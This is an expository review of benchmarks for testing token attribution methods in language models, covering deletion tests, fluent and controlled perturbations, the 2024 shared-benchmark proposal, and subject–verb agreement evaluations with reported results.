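# Benchmarks of controlled text perturbations for testing explanations of language models

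## Attribution methods and why they are hard to test

Attribution methods score each word of a text for how much it contributed to a model's output. Researchers also call these scores salience, relevance or importance. People use them to check whether a language model reached its answer for an acceptable reason. For example, they might check whether a film-review classifier responded to "dreadful" or to the director's name. The scores are hard to test because nobody has a list of the right scores to compare them with. Designers of controlled text perturbation benchmarks try to supply one by altering sentences in a planned way, so that they know beforehand which word should matter. In 2024, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady called for a shared benchmark of this kind.

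A language model reads the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability of coming next. If "are" gets a logit of 9 and "is" gets 6, much of that 9 reflects reasons for expecting any verb. To explain why "are" beat "is", it is therefore better to explain the difference between the two logits, here 3, called the contrastive target. An attribution method might give 2.6 to "keys", −0.5 to "cabinet" (a singular noun that favours "is") and small amounts to the rest. Most English speakers would accept those scores, but they may not describe what happened inside the model.

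### The main families

Gradient methods start from the vector that represents each token inside the network. The gradient measures how fast the target changes with small changes to that vector, and its length can serve as the token's score. The length is never negative, so it cannot separate words that favour "are" from words that favour "is". Gradient times input uses the dot product of the gradient and the vector, which can be positive or negative and roughly estimates the effect of shrinking the vector to zero.

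Both scores depend only on the immediate neighbourhood of the text, and a well-fitted model can be almost flat there, with gradients near zero even for words that matter. Integrated gradients gets round this with a baseline *b* that stands for the absence of information, often a vector of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the real input *x* in *m* small steps and averages the gradients on the way:

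score of token *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) · average, over *k* = 1 to *m*, of the gradient at *b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)

With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the target at the real text and the target at the baseline.

Perturbation methods need no access to gradients. The simplest, erasure, removes one word, reruns the model and uses the drop in the target output as that word's score. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the output for each and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of this linear model are the scores. SHAP treats attribution as a problem from game theory, how to divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly, with the words as the players. Its common variant, KernelSHAP, also fits a weighted linear model to altered copies.

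Decomposition methods work backwards from the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target value and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs so that the total stays the same. The families of attribution methods overlap more than their descriptions suggest. On some simple networks, one version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input.

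Each method requires a choice that the model does not determine, such as a baseline, a way of sampling altered copies or a conservation rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which conflicting explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods satisfy different axioms. This is a fair point, but it gives little help to someone who finds that one method attributes a prediction to "keys" and another attributes it to "the".

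### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with none, because the judge will mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning.

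An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, yet the highlighting has no connection with how the model works. They therefore reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They also reject human judgement, because people who could tell which words the model had used would not need the explanation, and human-provided gold labels, because these reflect what a model *should* do. The objection to gold labels applies to any benchmark whose designer decides that "keys" is the word that matters. Such a benchmark needs further evidence that the model relies on that word.

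### Deletion tests

Most researchers have avoided human labels by using the model's own behaviour as the measure. The usual form comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. With invented numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of its prediction, say 0.95 for "positive".
2. Rank the words by attribution score and select the top few.
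3. Delete the selected words and run the model again. If the probability falls to 0.40, *comprehensiveness* is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. A high value is good, since it means that the selected words made a difference.
4. Run the model on the selected words alone. If the probability is 0.90, *sufficiency* is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Here a low value is good, since those words nearly reproduce the prediction by themselves.

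DeYoung and colleagues repeat this with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results, so that the score does not depend on one cut-off. Their results show that a method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on measured faithfulness. On film reviews, attention weights (internal numbers that set how much each token draws on the others) agreed more closely than LIME with the words that human annotators had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a precision–recall measure, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129.

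Researchers still regularly use deletion tests. For instance, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) bases its claim of faithfulness on tests that delete whole sentences, and reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. These tests need few resources and no annotators, but they are a weak substitute for known answers.

One weakness of testing attributions by deleting words is that it assumes words contribute independently. In "superb, simply superb", deleting one "superb" may not change the model's prediction, because the other still expresses the same praise. An attribution method would then score worse for choosing a word that the model did use.

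Another problem is that deletion tests favor methods that resemble deletion. Erasure computes its scores by nearly the same operation as the test, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with insight into the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) show in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* how well a method can score by optimizing the metric directly. They tried random subsets of words, computed the metric for each and kept the best. With the same number of model runs, this search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons.

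### Text unlike the training data

The most serious objection is that deleting words can leave an input that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the model learned from. A review with half its words masked is one example. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a fall in accuracy could then come from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. They propose removing the selected features from the training data as well and retraining the model from scratch. This takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

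Hase and colleagues find the diagnosis incomplete. They argue that for a given trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the output to change. They are concerned with where the new output comes from. If a classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then tested by swapping the word for a mask token, every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never occurred in training. That output comes from the random starting weights and the designer's settings, and nobody expects an explanation to reflect those.

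Test results also depend a good deal on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways and compared the resulting accuracy. For one model on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did. They then added masked copies of the inputs to the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. After this training, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search on one question-answering dataset fell from 55.8 to 31.6. A large part of the original score seems to have come from the model's erratic behaviour on text with words removed.

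*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that masking counts as a valid intervention only if the model saw masked contexts in training. Someone testing an existing chatbot usually cannot arrange for such training. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a damaged prompt can also have stranger effects on chat models, including refusals.

### Fluent replacements

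One way to avoid broken text is to replace the selected words with others that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) built a test on this idea in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. Their test is for autoregressive models, which predict the next token and usually haven't been trained on masked text.

Their design uses two models, a predictor and an editor. The predictor, Gemma-2b, is a small model that classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by their importance to that decision. The editor has been trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. It receives the text with the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens masked, together with the predictor's second most likely label, and writes a fluent version meant to flip the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, the process repeats with another 10 per cent of the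 tokens masked, up to 50 per cent. The attribution method that needs the least masking to flip the prediction counts as the most faithful.

They measured how improbable 200 original sentences were under the predictor and set a threshold at the 99th percentile, so about 1 per cent of ordinary sentences would exceed it. To compare how unnatural each kind of replacement was, they counted the altered texts above this threshold as out of distribution. The table gives the percentage of SST-2 texts out of distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma, averaged over masking levels from 10 to 50 per cent. Each column heading names the attribution method that selected the tokens.

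| How the selected tokens were replaced | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Editor (Pythia-2.8B) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deleted outright | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Hidden from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

Outright deletion of tokens selected by gradient norm pushed about 20 per cent of texts out of distribution, compared with 81 per cent for tokens selected by KernelSHAP. A deletion test would therefore have judged the two methods on differently damaged texts.

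For Gemma fine-tuned on the task, the rates in all these cells were 2.3 per cent or less, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as resilience to corrupted input. It may also mean that the detector had become less sensitive, since they note that fine-tuning erodes the general linguistic knowledge that such detection relies on.

On SST-2, with the fine-tuned predictor and the smallest editor, gradient norm needed 33.5 per cent of tokens masked and erasure 35.5, compared with 44.6 for random scores. Integrated gradients needed 45.7, no better than chance, though it ran with only five steps and a zero baseline, which may have held it back. With the instruction-tuned predictor, no method consistently beat random scores on news classification. These 2024 results come from small models on classification tasks, so the ranking should not be applied to current systems without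 a new test. The test's design has a more lasting weakness, which is that an editor may flip the label through some quirk of the predictor, and this counts as a success for the attribution method even though the editor caused it.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

Another remedy is to make deletion probabilistic. Two metrics from 2024, Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness), treat each attribution score as a probability between 0 and 1. In Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector 80 per cent of the time and otherwise has it set to zero. The metric then measures how close the model's output stays to the original, relative to an all-zero input. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens tend to be set to zero.

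In January 2026, Huang and Chan identified a flaw in Soft-NS in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. A method that gives high scores throughout a text keeps more of it, so the output stays closer to the original. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, which was better than the 0.086 to 0.089 for earlier gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients, which kept 18 to 21 words.

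Huang and Chan's correction equalises the expected share of tokens retained. It raises every score in a text to a power α, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, and picks α so that the average score equals a chosen share π. At π = 0.3, for example, any two methods being compared both keep 30 per cent of the tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

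On corrected Soft-NS, random scores drop to last place on average for both of the main models tested. On corrected Soft-NC, they still beat at least two real methods on each model. Huang and Chan's own method ranks first on corrected Soft-NC, but they chose how many network layers it combines by its results on these same metrics. The correction removes one unfair advantage and should be standard for the soft metrics. But zeroed vectors are still not text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, and there is still no right answer to compare the scores with.

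### Two meanings of "perturbation"

All of these tests perturb an input to score an explanation. The attribution method first ranks the words, the test alters words chosen by that ranking, and the score depends on how much the model's output changes. The same is true of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fluent edits, since the attribution method still determines where the edits go.

In a benchmark of controlled perturbations, the designer changes a text in a way that has a predictable effect before any attribution method is applied. For example, changing "The keys to the cabinet" to "The key to the cabinet" changes the correct verb from "are" to "is". The attribution method then scores the words in each version and is graded on whether it scores the changed noun highest. Both versions are ordinary English and nothing has to be masked or deleted, which largely avoids the problem of damaged text. However,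 the designer needs a reason to believe that the model relies on that noun, because English grammar only determines which verb is correct.

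## The 2024 proposal for a shared set of perturbed sentences

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) proposed a benchmark of deliberately altered sentences whose decisive words are known beforehand. The position paper covers methods that explain a model's choice of next token by scoring the words before it, and includes no dataset or experiments. The researchers knew of no comprehensive benchmark of this kind and asked others to build one to test how attribution methods handle meaning, syntax and grammar.

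Amara and colleagues object that researchers usually involve people only at the end, to ask whether finished explanations look right. Under the proposal, linguists would design the perturbations. End-users would help choose which outputs to explain and say how long an explanation should be, and machine-learning practitioners would handle the model, the data and the metrics. The table lists the 17 challenges that Amara and colleagues identify and the group they mainly expect to address each one.

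| Stage | Challenge | Main group |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choosing an output worth explaining | End-users |
| Data | Finding the decisive words | Linguists |
| Data | Choosing among kinds of perturbation | Linguists |
| Data | Choosing replacement words | Practitioners |
| Data | Separating direct and indirect effects of a change | Practitioners |
| Data | Measuring how much a change affects the explanation | Practitioners |
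| Explanation | Random sampling of the next token | Practitioners |
| Explanation | Words split into several tokens | Practitioners |
| Explanation | Information lost when scores become a list of words | End-users |
| Explanation | Choosing the cut-off for an important word | End-users |
| Evaluation | Ground truth for only some of the words | Practitioners |
| Evaluation | Deciding what score is good enough | Practitioners |
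| Evaluation | Text unlike the training data | Practitioners |
| Evaluation | Measuring the similarity of two explanations | Practitioners |
| Evaluation | Deciding when a prediction has really changed | Practitioners, with the other two |
| Evaluation | Separating syntax from meaning | Linguists |
| Evaluation | Covering enough of the language | Practitioners |

### Choosing the output and the decisive word

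An output is worth explaining only if earlier words strongly influence it. Amara and colleagues hold that determiners often don't depend on the words before them, so "a" would be a poor target in the example "My grandmother is a loving". Some function words should still be suitable targets. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the form of "are" depends on "keys". The designer must also decide how much output to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) treats explaining one token and explaining a whole generated passage as separate problems.

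The next task is to find the decisive word. Amara and colleagues pair the unfinished sentence "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be" with a version that replaces "loving" with "strict". The first might continue with "strict" and the second with "kind". Amara and colleagues want a decisive word to be both necessary and sufficient for the prediction, but "loving" isn't sufficient by itself. "However" signals a contrast, and if "and" replaced it, the two continuations would probably swap. The pair therefore suggests that "loving" matters but not that it matters most, so a method that scored "however" higher would not be obviously wrong.

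The 2024 proposal would give this task to linguists, though it suggests that a well-trained neural network might automate it. Earlier researchers looked for the word whose replacement changes the output most. Unlike a linguist's judgement, this provides evidence about the model, but it shares the bias of deletion tests towards methods like erasure. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise this use of one attribution method as the ground truth for another. They could make any of three methods score best by changing only how their test altered the words.

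Automating the checks on finished sentences creates a different problem. Designers of minimal pairs normally ask native speakers whether the intended contrast is real. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies the use of language models for this task, with 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs that have individual human judgements. It reports that validation by language models makes a benchmark easier for the kind of model it is supposed to test.

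### Changing one thing at a time

Amara and colleagues recommend changing a single token, so that any effect must come from that token. Software can change a noun from singular to plural, but changes of meaning are harder to automate. For these, they suggest choosing replacements by distance in an embedding space, where words with similar meanings have nearby vectors. A small change would use a word within a maximum distance of the original, and a large change would use one beyond a minimum distance. For example, they replace "park" in "My sister went to the park and saw a" with "school" and then "basement".

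The designer has to choose these distances by judgement, and it is uncertain which layer of a model has the best vectors for this. Distance in meaning also doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. A basement is unlike a park, but "man" could follow all three versions, and then the place would not decide the output.

Changes that add or move words can affect the explanation indirectly, by changing the prediction, or directly, by changing the number or order of the words that receive scores. Amara and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph to separate the two effects. Replacing one word with another mostly avoids the direct effect, unless the new word has a different number of tokens. For example, a tokenizer may split "Himalayas" into "Himal" and "ayas".

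To claim that a method responds to meaning but not to syntax, a researcher needs perturbations that change only one of them. Replacing a noun with an unrelated noun changes the meaning but not the syntax. Changing the syntax without changing the meaning is harder. "The students saw their friends after class" can become "The students saw them after class", but the second sentence no longer says that the people were friends. Moving an adverb is sometimes safer. Amara and colleagues accept that nobody could test every possible change and doubt that any benchmark could cover all the properties that matter, so they settle for varied datasets that each reveal something about a method.

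### Accuracy, faithfulness and coherency

The proposal has three measures. *Accuracy* compares the scores with the known decisive words. The ground truth is incomplete because nobody knows what score "individual" should get in the sentence about the grandmother. Amara and colleagues also don't specify how to make the comparison. A test could check whether the decisive word ranks near the top or whether its score passes a threshold. It could also compute the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the scores and a list with 1 for each decisive word and 0 for the rest.

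This choice can reverse a result. In an invented example, two methods score the words of a ten-word sentence in which one word is decisive. Method A gives the decisive word 0.5, another word 0.6 and the rest zero. Method B gives the decisive word 0.3 and each of the other nine 0.2. B does better on rank because it puts the decisive word first. A does better on cosine similarity, by 0.64 to 0.45, and only A gives the decisive word a score above a threshold of 0.4.

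*Faithfulness* has a narrow meaning here: it is the result of a deletion test similar to sufficiency.

*Coherency* compares the explanations of the two sentences in a pair. The designer predicts from the type of change whether the explanations should be alike, then checks whether the prediction holds. For instance, "hungry" is the predicted word in both "After dinner, they are not hungry" and "After dinner, none of them is hungry". An explanation method should give the negation the same importance in both sentences, even though its form and position differ. Because the sentences differ in length, Amara and colleagues suggest comparing the altered words separately from the rest. One advantage of coherency is that the designer doesn't need to know the right score for every word.

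### The trial on negated sentences

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) tried out coherency before the position paper. It introduced a variant of SHAP that accounts for grammar. Standard SHAP averages a word's contribution over all possible groups of the other words. SyntaxShap uses only groups that follow the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. A weighted version gives more importance to words near the top of the tree.

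The trial used 267 pairs of short sentences that differed in negation, such as the presence of "not" or a choice between "with" and "without". The model was Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. In 90 pairs it predicted the same next token for both sentences. For example, it predicted "super" after both "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a". In the other 177 the predictions differed, as with "died" after "A person has" and "right" after "A person has no". The test then had four steps:

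1. Score the words in each sentence and convert the scores to ranks.
2. Leave out the negation words, so that both lists have the same length.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists.
4. Average the similarities in each group and take the difference between the groups.

A method does well if its explanations are more alike when the prediction stays the same than when it changes. Both versions of SyntaxShap separated these two cases better than LIME, erasure and two other forms of SHAP.

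This suggests that SyntaxShap's scores follow changes in the prediction more closely, but the test cannot show whether it finds the decisive word. Step 2 removes the word that the designers changed, so a method could rank "not" last every time and still do well. Cosine similarity also separates short lists of ranks poorly. With four words ranked from 1 to 4, two opposite rankings still have a similarity of 0.67. The groups also contain different sentences. Because SyntaxShap depends on the dependency tree as well as on the model, differences in sentence structure between the groups could account for part of its advantage.

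Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 negated sentences in which Mistral's prediction ignored the negation, such as "A father is not a father". They expected the negation word to rank low, but SyntaxShap ranked it first in more than 80 per cent of cases. SyntaxShap had also done best on a deletion test with these data. When Mistral was given only the highest-ranked half of the words, the total probability of its ten most likely predictions fell by 0.449 with the weighted version of SyntaxShap and by 0.574 with random scores. Amara and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation may not match human expectations.

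That may be right, but the expectation could be wrong. "Not" might have influenced the prediction without the model processing it as a negation. Comparing the probability of "father" with and without "not" would help settle this. If the probability hardly changed, the high rank would look suspicious.

### When a small edit changes the model's reasoning

Ju and colleagues object to research that treats unstable scores as evidence against an attribution method. When two similar texts get different explanations, the model may have processed them differently, in which case the explanations should differ. This objection also applies to coherency.

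In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) altered 872 sentences from film reviews and compared the integrated gradients scores before and after. Misspellings left the predicted label unchanged but shifted the scores substantially in 86 per cent of cases. Synonyms, such as "resplendent" for "gorgeous", did so in 67 per cent. Atmakuri and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is not robust to these changes. However, they had deliberately misspelled the highest-scoring word. A classifier that can't recognise "astoumding" has to rely on other words, and a faithful method's scores should reflect that.

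Ju and colleagues point out that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two labels even random reasoning would give the same one half the time. They tested this with a model that first selects 20 per cent of the words in a sentence, then classifies the sentence from those words alone. They replaced 10 per cent of the words with synonyms, kept only versions with the same prediction, and searched for those in which the selected words changed most. For 31.8 per cent of sentences, they found a version whose selected words had no overlap with the original's, even when they counted synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20 per cent of the words, this rose to 50.5 per cent. Because they searched for the worst cases on a specially built model, the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is in ordinary pairs.

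Mistral predicted "super" for both sentences in the SyntaxShap trial, but it may not have reached that prediction in the same way each time. The assumption that different predictions need different explanations is also doubtful. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" need different verbs, but the first noun should rank highest in both explanations. The trial's scoring would penalise a method that correctly ranked it highest in both. The position paper's version of coherency can avoid this mistake because the designer sets the expectation for each type of pair.

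There is also a theoretical reason not to demand stable explanations in every case. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can produce explanations that both vary smoothly with the input and reliably show people how to change that input to get a better outcome.

The best reply to Ju and colleagues is to measure how much the model changed and judge the explanation against that. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose this ratio, of which they take the largest value over many slightly altered inputs:

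instability = proportional change in the explanation ÷ proportional change in the model's internal representation

If the explanation and the internal representation both change by 40 per cent, the ratio is 1. If the explanation changes by 40 per cent but the representation changes by only 2 per cent, the ratio is 20 and the explanation looks unreliable. Another version divides by the change in the logits, for models whose internals are inaccessible.

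This largely answers the objection, because a method no longer scores worse for following a real change in the model. But Agarwal and colleagues tested it on tables of personal data, such as credit records, and language adds difficulties. Researchers have to choose which layer to measure, and a change in that layer may not affect the output. The proportional change in a word's score also becomes very large if the original score was close to zero.

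Ju and colleagues suggest training the model to resist small adversarial changes, but this replaces the model that needed explaining. They also suggest excluding low-confidence predictions. This is easy and would suit almost any benchmark, though a confident model can still reach the same answer in two different ways. Even with these precautions, low coherency is a reason to investigate a method but not enough to reject it.

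### Partial versions since 2024

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published the full benchmark. The closest work is *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), whose public dataset of sentences has labelled ground truth but covers only subject–verb agreement.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,000 items with a different design. Each item joins a story passage to a science passage and ends with a question that only the science passage answers. In one example, the story is about a woman returning to her village, and the question is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly happens. A method scores well if it gives weight to the labelled words in the science passage and little to the story.

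The labels for what should matter come from two other language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, although a caption describes them as human-annotated. The results are also hard to interpret because Pramanik and colleagues report scores of up to 5.10 for their own method, when by the stated definition that score cannot exceed 1.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) addresses part of the problem by studying how attributions change when a prompt contains redundant text. Its method, RISE, was less sensitive to redundancy than competing methods, even where its rankings were slightly less stable. This is further evidence that stability alone is a poor guide to an attribution's quality.

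*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses minimal pairs to test models rather than attribution methods. It measures how improbable each token is under the model and checks whether the difference in probability between the two sentences is concentrated on the expected word. A benchmark builder could use the same check to discard pairs that don't affect the model as intended before scoring attributions.

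## Subject–verb agreement as a test with a known answer

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", English grammar makes "are" depend on "keys" and no other noun. This makes agreement a better test than the grandmother sentences in the 2024 proposal, because the decisive word in those sentences is debatable. Parsing software can also find a verb's subject, so researchers can label thousands of ordinary sentences without annotators.

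Researchers used subject–verb agreement to test models before they used it to test attributions. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained a small LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong only 0.83 per cent of the time, but a version given only the nouns was still wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Most sentences are easy because the subject is often right next to the verb.

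The harder sentences contain attractors, which here means nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number, such as "cabinet". When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to about 6 per cent and the nouns-only version's to at least 40 per cent. Attractors are also useful for testing attributions, because a poor method may pick out the attractor instead of the subject.

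A similar network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that such networks do learn agreement if they are large enough. This made the test more useful for attributions, since there is little point in looking for the subject's influence in a model that doesn't use the subject.

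### The pointing game

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used the same sentences to test attribution methods. A method gets a hit if it gives the subject its highest score. They called this a pointing game, after a similar test for image models, and ran it on about 1.4 million correct predictions by each of four recurrent networks.

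Choosing a word at random hit the subject 27 per cent of the time, and always choosing the word before the verb hit it about 66 per cent of the time. LRP hit it 86 to 91 per cent of the time. LIMSSE, a variant of LIME that samples short stretches of text, reached at most 67 per cent, barely more than choosing the word before the verb. Its samples were at most six words long, so it could miss a subject far from the verb. Yet LIMSSE did best in most of Poerner and colleagues' other tests, so a method's rank on one kind of test is a poor guide to its rank on another. Those other tests used documents made of ten sentences from different reviews or newsgroup posts, and a method scored a hit if its top word came from a text with the label that the model had predicted.

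Poerner and colleagues also scored about 20,000 wrong predictions per network. For these, a hit meant choosing a noun whose grammatical number matched the model's wrong prediction. LRP did so in 52 to 63 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent for random choices. This check is valuable because a method that always highlighted the grammatical subject, without using the model, would score perfectly on the correct predictions but fail on many of the wrong ones. SyntaxShap uses the dependency tree, which could give it the same unfair advantage.

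The labels sometimes leave out relevant words. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" also shows that the verb should be plural. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute scores unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That holds only if the labelling errors affect all methods equally. If a model relied on "few", a method that reported this would score lower than one that merely favoured nouns.

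### Testing consistency as well

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested plausibility and faithfulness. For plausibility, they divided the nouns before the verb into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which don't. The highest-scoring cue must score higher than the highest-scoring attractor if the model predicts the correct number, and lower if it predicts the wrong one.

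This criterion is more lenient than the pointing game because any noun of the right number counts as a cue. One test sentence begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A model correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three attribution methods gave their highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject, "fact". They would still pass because "recovery" is also singular.

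Ding and Koehn also noticed that the choice of verb depends on more than number. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" explains why the verb is plural, but "polling station" helps explain why it is "vote" rather than "sing". They therefore replaced the model's final layer with one trained to predict only the number. Contrastive targets achieve much the same without altering the model, since "vote" and "votes" differ only in number.

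Their two faithfulness tests check whether scores stay consistent. One swaps nouns for others of the same grammatical number and correlates the scores before and after. The other compares the model's scores with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, passed the plausibility test 95 per cent of the time on constructed agreement sentences with an LSTM, compared with 89 per cent for integrated gradients. But in cases where the model chose the right number, SmoothGrad's scores before and after the noun swap had a correlation of only 0.48, compared with 0.74 for integrated gradients.

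The consistency results are open to Ju and colleagues' objection that a model can reach the same answer in different ways. The smaller model is an especially doubtful standard, since it may have learned a different way to make the same predictions. Still, the two kinds of test revealed different failures, and Ding and Koehn sensibly recommend running them on the exact model someone wants to explain.

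### A benchmark of natural sentences

The most thorough version of the agreement test so far is *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, by Arras, Puri and colleagues. They started with 29,985 Wikipedia sentences derived from Linzen and colleagues' data, each with one to four attractors, and prepared them as follows:

1. They removed 46 sentences in which the singular and plural forms of the verb were identical.
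2. They used a dependency parser to find each verb's subject, and removed 1,005 sentences in which it did not identify an ordinary nominal subject.
3. They removed another 148 in which the software did not recognise a present-tense verb. This left 28,786 sentences.
4. For each model, they removed sentences in which either verb form was more than one token, so that they could compare two single logits. After this and a few smaller checks, 28,602 sentences remained for GPT-2 and similar numbers for the other models.

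Arras and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They gave GPT-2 and Llama the sentence up to the verb, and gave BERT, which fills gaps in a text, the whole sentence with the verb masked. They used contrastive targets, which compared the verb form to which the model assigned the higher probability with the other form. They scored only correct predictions, which made up 92 to 97 per cent of the total.

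Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced the attribution method ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. All six models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position in the text and mix in information from other positions at each layer. ALTI-Logit measures how much each position's vector adds to the target, then estimates how much of that vector came from each input word. If two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and a word accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, the word's score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

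The other method, AttnLRP, is a version of LRP. Earlier versions for transformers treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. AttnLRP also passes some of the score back through the calculation that produced those weights, so a word can get credit for directing the model's attention to another word.

### Four ways of scoring

Arras and colleagues used four metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1 and averaged over the sentences. The ground truth is the set of tokens in the subject, usually just one token.

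- *Top-k pointing* gives 1 if any of the *k* highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject, and 0 otherwise. They used *k* = 2.
- *Mean reciprocal rank* uses 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked subject token, so second place earns 0.5 and fourth place 0.25.
- *Relevance mass accuracy* is the sum of the positive scores on the subject divided by the sum of all positive scores in the text.
- *Per-token accuracy* is the share of tokens with the expected sign. Subject tokens should have positive scores, and all other tokens should have negative scores or zero.

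The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for all six models. "Gradient" refers to the length of the gradient, and the random baseline is the average of ten runs with random scores.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
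| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit does best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models. Gradient times input is no better than chance on GPT-2 small and only a little better on Llama-3.2-1B. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method depends on the model family. One clue is that in the Llama examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the marker that opens every text. If the ranking included this marker, a method that put it first and the subject second would get only 0.5.

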